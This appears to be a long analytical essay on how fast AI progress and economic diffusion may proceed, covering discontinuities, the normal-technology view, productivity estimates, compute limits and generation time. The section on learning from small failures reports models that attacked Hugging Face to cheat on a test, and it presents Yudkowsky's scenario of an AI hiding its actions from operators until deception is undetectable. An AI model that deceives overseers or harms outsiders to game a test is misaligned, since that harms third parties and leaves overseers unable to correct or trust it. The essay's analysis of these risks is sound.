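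Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust discontinuity. This is too high as an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers had gone looking for discontinuities. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a broader set of 50 technologies and estimates that about four of them, or 8%, had discontinuities. Even so, Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought.

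We may learn more about AI from the causes of these jumps than from how many there were. Aeroplanes got steadily faster from 1903, but they could not cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped even though aircraft speed had not. AI could have a similar effect if its skills improve gradually but an employer can use it only once it can do the whole job. Such jumps can be predictable. Grace thinks anyone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the one that came with intercontinental missiles.

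She also noticed, on a quick look, that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. If the pattern is real, a sudden leap in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress.

### Altman's gentle singularity

The best-known popular version of the continuous view is Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*. He expected AI systems to start producing novel insights in 2026, and robots to start doing real-world tasks perhaps in 2027. He thought people would soon take each advance for granted. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would get richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never afford before. Altman expected the transition to feel "impressive but manageable" to the people living through it.

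He supported this by pointing out that a forecast of 2025's AI would have sounded crazy in 2020, yet most people got used to the AI itself. This is good evidence that people can adapt to AI that helps them with their work, but much weaker evidence that they can adapt when AI does the research and the pace of change keeps rising.

In July 2026, Altman still expected superintelligence to be "hugely positive", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. By December he had changed his emphasis, telling a podcast that he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. He wanted a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". According to Stanciuc, Altman is a natural accelerationist and came to this conclusion with regret. He also found it hard to have any strong intuition about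 what the coming models would do, although the 2025 essay had described most of the path ahead as "now lit".

He also seems to have lost some faith in society's ability to adapt. In the essay, he wrote that wide access to AI would let society learn from its mistakes once researchers had solved the alignment problem. In the December remarks that Sanders quotes, he said that limiting AI self-improvement was more important than requiring companies to release each model to the public before using it for automated research.

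### Learning from small failures

A continuous take-off is attractive for safety mainly because weak systems should fail before strong ones do, while people can still recover. For example, OpenAI could still shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face, and developers learned from the attack that a model may harm outsiders to cheat on a test. If the first model to do this had been far more capable, developers might have learned this too late.

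Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, relies on this kind of learning when he argues that gradual development and countermeasures will keep catastrophic risks manageable. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the two men's reasoning in podcast interviews and finds that both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast AI capabilities will advance and whether people can recover from failures. A continuous take-off would support LeCun's position on speed, but it would support his position on recovery only if the small failures resemble the large ones.

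Even if AI improves gradually, people may not get small failures to learn from. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators. It does nothing wrong, because they would catch it. A slightly better successor can hide everything, so it acts. Its behaviour changes suddenly even though the ability to deceive has grown smoothly, and until then the operators have seen only a well-behaved machine. The scenario assumes that the AI has aims of its own and plans around being caught, which is also the case in which people would most need early warnings.

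Institutions may also be too slow to use the warnings they get. Davidson once predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and at most another year to become significantly superhuman. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski. Yudkowsky pointed out that governments failed to rush to build more vaccine factories during Covid, even though its waves were fairly predictable. Christiano shared some of this worry and wrote that people "could easily drop the ball" unless they prepared in advance.

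Progress can also be continuous inside an AI company but look sudden to the public. If a company builds four models in sixteen months and releases only the last, the public sees the gains from all four at once. Sarma and colleagues think the share of AI research done by AI is the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and that the companies are best placed to track it. Outsiders' estimates from indirect signals will be far less reliable, but competition gives each company a reason to keep its figures private. Any published figures would also have to come more than once a year to be timely if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

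## The case that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations change much more slowly than AI models do. They reject the assumption, which most people who expect a fast or continuous take-off make, that the economy will change soon after AI can do a job.

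A technology can be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still be important and hard to predict. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that AI companions and the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users took most observers by surprise. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject the picture of it as something like a separate species, which might become superintelligent and decide its own future. They offer their view as a recommendation as well as a forecast.

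### The stages between a model and the economy

The essay divides the path from a new method to a changed economy into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion follows as organisations, laws and norms adjust. Narayanan later arranged this path into four stages. The table is based on his slides for a World Bank conference, with software as the example, and on the delays the essay describes.

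| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability | Researchers crowd around the same ideas, and experiments on people take time |
| Products | AI code editors | Trials of whether professionals work better with them | Models that do well on tests fail unpredictably in use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
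| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and norms have to change |

Turning a model into a product is slow mainly because models are not reliable enough. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote he gave to machine learning researchers in July, Narayanan described an AI agent with an accuracy of 70%. If the agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a firm can give it those tasks and do the rest itself, but if it might fail at any task, the firm has to check all its work. The benchmarks his team examined give the same score in both cases. The team also measured reliability separately, in models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points while accuracy had risen sharply.

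Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Kapoor and Narayanan also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict whether individuals will do things such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old.

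Slow adoption can in turn delay better products. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved similarly, as better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. In most workplaces, much of what experienced staff know is not written down. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect AI to learn each sector's work separately, and sometimes each organisation's.

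### The precedent of electricity

Adaptation is the slowest stage. The main historical evidence is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts, gears and belts. At first, many owners replaced steam power with electric power and left the rest of the factory as it was, which saved them little. The large gains came when owners ran wires to a separate motor on each machine, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, along a production line. Workers had more autonomy, so managers had to hire and train them differently, and firms in many industries had to experiment to find out what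 worked.

Narayanan thinks people make the same mistake when they imagine an AI agent as a "drop-in replacement" for a human worker. He expects firms to take a couple of decades to reorganise work around AI, and thinks they have hardly begun, even in software.

The comparison with electricity may overstate how long AI will take to spread. Part of those forty years went into improving electrical technology itself. Nikola Tesla, for example, patented his alternating-current motor only in 1888. Factory owners were also reluctant to scrap working steam engines and the buildings designed around them, whereas an office that adopts AI has little equipment to discard. But the office may still have to change job descriptions, habits and chains of approval that took years to settle, so the need to reorganize work seems likely to slow AI too.

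### AI research and the authors' revisions

If AI took over AI research, the first stage would speed up enormously. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that their case would still hold, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. For example, a better design does not shorten a clinical trial or change a law. They concluded that people did not need to "fret as much" about how fast capabilities advance, and could concentrate on how to deploy AI.

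Narayanan was more cautious in his July keynote, where he said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still did not expect self-improvement to put people out of work suddenly. He treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four achievements, none of which implies any of the others. Researchers have for years had automated searches that test thousands of small changes and keep those that help. A system that did this would improve itself in a sense, but doing so would be very different from replacing the worldwide community of AI researchers.

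He thought the second was still far away, partly because AI does best at tasks whose results are easy to check, and nobody knows how to check for creativity. He said that language models seemed nowhere close to major scientific inventions, except possibly in a few narrow areas. That judgement now looks weak in mathematics. By August, Axios was reporting that OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Proofs are easy to check, so these results fit his claim about where AI does best, but they make it harder to argue that easily checked work isn't creative.

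In September, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its AI development AI was doing, Narayanan made an argument that set aside the creative limits of current systems. He wrote that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, but people will still do the hard-to-define work between tasks. People would therefore remain a bottleneck even if AI did every specified task. He doesn't expect AI to meet the growth equation's condition that it do all the research.

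He also called this bottleneck a good thing because it gives people points at which to oversee the process. People could lose that control with "full RSI", in which AI builds its own successors in a closed loop. He called such a loop a more important and more tractable target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing a company uses. He has not shortened his forecast for the economy. His clearest revision is that he now sees something AI companies might do internally, before any deployment, as a reason for governments to step in.

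### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor otherwise oppose nonproliferation, their term for limits on who may build or release powerful AI. They prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Their example is phishing, the use of emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A marketer and a criminal can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so restricting the model would block honest users without reliably stopping dishonest ones. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

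*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that restrictions on AI are unlikely to last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is very hard to get, but the core techniques of AI are well known, and the paper estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would need stricter and stricter controls, perhaps including approval for each new model. If the controls failed because someone stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one, a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

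Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow diffusion does not protect anyone from attackers, because a criminal can use a new model without reorganising a company. This is a serious problem for their policy, since the defenders they worry about most include hospitals, schools and power grids, which adopt technology slowly. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in such places and to reward people who report weaknesses, but they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. They also admit that one of their proposals, the open release of models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control if they are wrong about the technology.

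In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes their view as treating AI as the latest in a line of technologies that includes electricity, the car and the internet. By their account, he agrees that AI will affect the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers are abnormal enough to justify restrictions on what companies may sell. His position is consistent, because how fast firms adopt AI and how much damage one user can do with it are separate questions.

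### Estimates of the productivity gain

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known estimate of a small economic effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a simple rule:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu drew on earlier research estimating that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the American economy, weighted by their economic value, and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of these within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggested that they cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving on these tasks was about 15%. Saving 15% on 4.6% of tasks gives a gain of about 0.7% over a decade, or 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year figure to roughly half a per cent, because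 the experiments had covered tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

The estimate is dated because the 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with writing and customer-service tools that were much weaker than today's agents. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same rule to other published figures and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24. If AI affected half of all tasks and cut their cost by 40%, the rule would give a 20% gain, or nearly 2% a year over a decade.

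The rule is still useful for showing that a large effect would require AI to change a large share of the economy's work and also make that work much cheaper. But it leaves out new products and faster science, so it cannot be used to test a forecast that depends on AI speeding up research.

Many people can use AI without it having a large effect on productivity. A survey from August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Kapoor and Narayanan put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that AI makes an hour of work 25% more productive.

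### The economy of 2026

More than a billion people now use AI, which shows that it reaches people very quickly, but not how much of their work it does. The 2024 survey found that generative AI had reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% within three. Kapoor and Narayanan object that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend on each, and that chatbots are often free while computers were expensive. Measured by hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than the computer.

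Output per hour is more relevant to their argument. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that it was 2.1% higher in American nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is about the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the past two years' range. This is good evidence that AI has not yet set off a general productivity boom, but it doesn't help in choosing between smaller estimates. The figure varies too much for Acemoglu's 0.07% a year to be visible, and other changes could easily hide even Aghion and Bunel's median. Firms that are reorganising also spend hours on work that will only raise output later, which lowers measured productivity at first.

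Total output looks more dramatic. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). The government had raised its earlier estimate partly because of business investment in the AI build-out and partly because of consumer spending. Companies invest according to what they expect from AI, and building a data centre adds to output even if nobody ever makes good use of it. Growth of this kind could therefore continue for some time without AI making other firms more productive. The 4.3% is also one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, so it is a poor guide to a trend.

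The evidence on young workers is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

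If AI were replacing beginners, we would expect a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs. The gap could also appear because technology firms, where many exposed jobs are, hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every fall in youth hiring, though it does not explain the American gap. None of the three findings suggests mass unemployment, but slower hiring would hurt young people first even if AI spread as gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

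Layoffs are an even less reliable sign. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, found that companies that blamed AI for job cuts were often under financial pressure. In a survey of over a thousand executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. New York State asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs whether AI played a part. By late May 2026, one company, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected. Companies may have reasons not to report AI's role, so the true share is probably higher, but AI-related cuts would have to be badly under-reported to account for most layoffs.

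These figures fit the slow view so far. But they are only weak evidence against a fast take-off, because advances in the laboratory probably take time to show up in national statistics. There would be strong evidence against the idea that AI itself will overcome the delays only if the economy still had not changed well after AI had taken over most research.

### Could AI do the work of adoption?

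That idea is the strongest reply to the electricity comparison. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but a capable AI system could study a firm's records, write the software that connects it to the firm's other systems, propose new procedures and teach them to the staff. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected that firms would find the models of the time laborious to integrate, but that future AI that works like a remote employee would be much easier. Such a system could arrive before firms had finished adopting earlier models, and its economic effect would then be sudden.

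AI might not need to learn every sector separately either. *Lab vs. Life*, a response to the essay, suggests that a superhuman AI programmer might have general skills, such as planning and managing its own work, that would let it advance quickly in other fields without much feedback.

Software seems to support the reply, because programmers changed how they work within about two years, far faster than factories electrified. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that from 2023 to 2025 the company's staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their files. By 2025 and 2026, agents were writing and editing whole files. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems.

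Narayanan and Kapoor answer that writing code was never the main constraint. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something that a team can test, maintain and take responsibility for. AI has greatly shortened the execution, but a person still has to understand the customer's needs at the start and the finished system at the end. They cite research on 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It found that AI agents increased the number of lines written eightfold but releases by only 30%.

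These numbers fit their account well. Narayanan puts the execution part at perhaps a third of the work. Even if AI reduced that third to no time, a team could finish at most 50% more projects. Employment also fits. A study by Federal Reserve economists found that the number of American software engineers is still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. The study left out self-employed engineers, so the real slowdown may be smaller.

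Even so, 30% more releases is a large gain so early in a tool's adoption, and much of the work of adopting AI elsewhere is connecting systems to one another. The 50% ceiling also holds only while people do all the deciding and delivering. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing both because today's AI is unreliable and because someone has to be accountable. But reliability may improve, and keeping people accountable is partly a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor want laws and professional norms to protect that choice, though a firm under pressure from competitors could choose differently.

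AI can spread without every firm being redesigned, because new firms can organise themselves around it from the start. Some investors are also buying ordinary businesses, such as dental and accounting practices, to rebuild them this way. Narayanan and Kapoor think this may be hype. If it works, AI could spread through the growth of new firms faster than old ones change, at least in trades where newcomers do not need years of regulatory approval.

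The slow view therefore looks strongest in medicine, law and public services, where institutions can insist on human approval, and weakest in unregulated office work. It would become less plausible if software releases began to rise nearly as fast as the amount of code, because that would suggest people no longer limited the pace of work in the field that adopted AI first. It might also mean they had stopped checking the code. Narayanan and Kapoor say one of the most critical gaps in our knowledge is the lack of data on how often firms use poorly supervised AI for high-stakes tasks.

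## What could limit the feedback loop

In the growth equation, better software provides more research labour, and more labour produces better software. Real research also needs chips for experiments, time to train models, people for whatever AI cannot do, and results from the physical world. People disagree about how fast AI will advance largely because they disagree about whether a huge number of AI systems doing research could make up for a shortage of any of these.

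### Compute for experiments

An AI laboratory that lost half the chips it uses for experiments might make up for the loss by hiring more researchers, who could choose experiments more carefully and learn more from each one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

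If researchers and experiments matter equally to begin with, a laboratory with a σ of 2.58 could make up for losing half its experiments with about 60% more researchers. With a σ of 1, it would have to double its number of researchers. With a σ of 0.5, no number of researchers would be enough.

In a software explosion, the number of researchers soars while the number of chips stays the same. The table shows how much total research effort would then grow in the same imaginary laboratory.

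| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 1.98 times | Just under 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | About 330 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of four AI companies. Their data run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. That gives only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute, and looked at how compute per employee changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages.

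They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured research compute in raw units, σ was 2.58, which implies that researchers could easily replace compute. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

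The estimates differ because frontier models grew so quickly. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which makes it look as if compute can replace staff. But each new model needed so much more compute that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as we would expect if staff could not replace experiments.

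One reason to prefer the second estimate is that accounting for model size completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But the second estimate also depends more on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report, which put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had been constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

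The two estimates imply different conditions for an explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r be above 1, the condition from the growth equation. If σ is below 1, it also requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

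Learning from small experiments is the usual answer to this limit, but it would work only if AI researchers kept getting better at it. OpenAI has used small experiments to predict some properties of GPT-4. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many, but this gain happens only once and does not change whether progress accelerates. More efficient software does not remove the limit either if experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, because it improves those models by the same factor. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly produce better ways to extrapolate from small experiments, though they regard the evidence as mixed.

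Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite gives another reason to doubt that software can advance without more chips. In that research, better methods for a model's main training raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some methods may therefore be of little use without more compute. However, companies that expected compute to keep growing had little reason to look for methods that work well without that growth, so they may be able to find more of them than past results suggest.

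Companies would also keep buying chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so even if extra researchers achieved nothing without extra experiments, progress could continue as the supply of compute grew. Progress would then depend on investors, electricity and planning permission. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

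### The time each round takes

Even with unlimited chips, each round of the loop takes time. Ord calls this the generation time and thinks most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

In the growth equation, if growth is faster than exponential, it goes to infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this is a result of the equation's particular form. Consider instead:

dA/dt = A · log A

This could describe a population of A researchers in which each person's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A. The solution is a double exponential, A(t) = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value. A squares at regular intervals, so if it rises from 10 to 100 in the first year, it reaches 10,000 in the second and 100 million in the third. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at every date.

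If a quantity A grows at the rate dA/dt = f(A), the time needed per unit of growth is 1/f(A). Ord adds up this time over all of A's growth to find out whether A reaches infinity in a finite time, which would be a singularity. The total is finite if f(A) = A², but infinite if f(A) = A · log A, because the time needed per unit then shrinks too slowly.

Only a narrow range of smooth equations behaves like this. But AI improves in steps, with one system helping to build the next, and this behaviour is normal in models with steps. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can exist by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite however large the improvements are.

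The table compares two hypothetical loops in which each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. In one, every generation takes three months. In the other, the first takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

| Generation | Ability (start = 1) | Total time, fixed generations | Length of this generation, if halving | Total time, if halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
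| 1 | 2 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 4 | 6 months | 6½ weeks | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 8 | 9 months | 3 weeks | 5.25 months |
| 5 | 32 | 15 months | 6 days | 5.8 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.5 years | 4 hours | 4 hours short of 6 months |
| 20 | About 1 million | 5 years | 15 seconds | 15 seconds short of 6 months |

If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into six months. Ord proves that the singularity depends on this shrinking time. Ability would still go to infinity within six months if each generation added only the same fixed amount, but it would never become infinite if it were squared every three months. The time must also shrink fast enough. If the second, third and fourth generations took a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the total time would grow without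 limit and there would be no singularity.

A rising growth rate is poor evidence of an approaching singularity. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but even if the pattern continued, it would not reach infinity in a finite time.

Training runs are probably the main obstacle to shorter generations. Chan and colleagues report that a run can take three months or more. A company can avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability sooner. It is unclear how far either approach can go. A company also cannot fully use the same efficiency gain both to shorten the next run and to make the next model more capable.

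Some loops are much faster. An AI agent can redesign the software that manages a model's tools and instructions in seconds. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. At the other extreme, developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that, once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how much the loop can amplify progress. Epoch AI thinks research that has to happen in sequence could also delay a singularity.

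Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Growth would start at its present, human-driven rate and speed up as AI shortened the generations. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate, then level off as AI approached some limit on its ability.

The transition could still be fast despite these limits. If generations could get no shorter than a month and each doubled ability, ability would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord warns that AI could make research dangerously fast just by speeding it up tenfold, without changing the shape of the curve. His argument is strong against a literal singularity, but it does little to rule out a decade of progress in a year.

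### Tasks that AI cannot do

Any work that people still have to do limits how fast AI research can go, but the limit rises as AI takes over more of that work. Davidson and colleagues add that a field can also speed up through its links to other fields and to the wider economy, which pays for research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

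The links between fields can determine whether progress accelerates. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software makes software research 0.7% faster, and that the same is true of chips. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, because each 1% improvement would have to speed up research by more than 1%. Now suppose that a 1% improvement in either field also makes research in the other 0.4% faster. If both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by about 1.1%, and progress accelerates. If the link were only 0.2%, research would speed up by about 0.9%, and progress would still slow down. For more complicated networks, Davidson and colleagues calculate a single number from all the links, the dominant eigenvalue, and growth is explosive if it is above 1.

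This result weakens the objection that one difficult field or task must stop the whole process. But it depends on fast automation, and there is little evidence about which tasks will be hard to automate.

Having more AIs do research might not help at all with the tasks that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do, which it calls capability, from how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute, which it calls efficiency. The standard model combines the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible.

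Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong the loop is now, while people still do part of the work. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without more people or chips.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, as they estimate, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

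The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that its model Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their productivity gain. Research depends on compute as well as labour, so making engineers four times as productive does not make research four times as fast.

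This does not show that a self-sustaining acceleration is far away. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and newer models probably add more per point than older ones did. The threshold also depends heavily on r. If r were 1.9, the central estimate for language models based on counts of published papers, the threshold would fall to about 8%, slightly below the estimated gain. The calculation also assumes the loop runs inside one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that companies sharing improvements can together produce a self-amplifying loop even when none has one alone.

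AI could also speed up only part of the work, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute. If AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one but cannot improve the other, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. A company could therefore see several months of startling progress and then a stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model cheaper to run, and less with new model designs.

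The gains might also be confined to certain abilities. AI could improve quickly at programming, mathematics and refining its own algorithms, but slowly at work whose results are harder to judge. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, so take-off could be rapid inside AI companies while the effects on the economy were modest. Narayanan likewise regards self-improving AI and economically transformative AI as separate achievements. But the first might lead to the second, since a system good only at AI research could discover a way for models to learn new skills from very few examples.

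### Slow tests in the physical world

A more intelligent scientist can choose better experiments but still has to wait for cells to divide. Luuk (2026), who works in machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that this limits how much intelligence can speed up discovery.

In his model, an agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability β, which represents its intelligence, it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction p of the hypotheses are useful. Its chance of choosing a useful one is:

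β + (1 − β) · p

Luuk gives a regular agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, the regular agent picks a useful one 19% of the time. The superintelligent agent does so 91% of the time, and so makes discoveries 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but it can't exceed a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1).

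Luuk tested this by simulating agents that had to make discoveries, some of which depended on earlier ones. In the physical setting, where each test took a hundred times as long as in the digital one, the superintelligent agent finished 8.9 times as fast as the regular agent. But even a perfect agent, which always chose the best hypothesis, needed about 900 units of time in the physical setting, compared with nine in the digital one.

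Luuk concludes that a fast take-off through physical invention faces a dilemma. Superintelligence adds little if the remaining problems are easy, because a regular agent solves them quickly too. It has a large advantage if they are hard, but mostly because the regular agent wastes time on dead ends. When he made three-quarters of the hypotheses useless, the superintelligent agent's advantage rose from 1.8 times to 7.5 times, although the time it needed hardly changed.

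The nine-times ceiling is less informative than it looks because it follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence, which covers only the choice of which hypothesis to test. A real scientist can also design an experiment that settles several questions, run many experiments at once, or find the answer in existing data. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out discovery by reasoning alone, but replies that such discoveries still need confirmation. His example is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012. He also mentions automated laboratories, but says only that his policy recommendations would hold even if such laboratories shortened experiments.

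The argument is more convincing if we drop the exact ceiling and keep the point that some tests take a minimum amount of time. It then counts strongly against Bostrom's fast take-off, over minutes, hours or days, if the AI needs new physical technology. It is much weaker against a fast take-off in the current sense, because a ninefold speed-up would fit a year of discoveries into six weeks.

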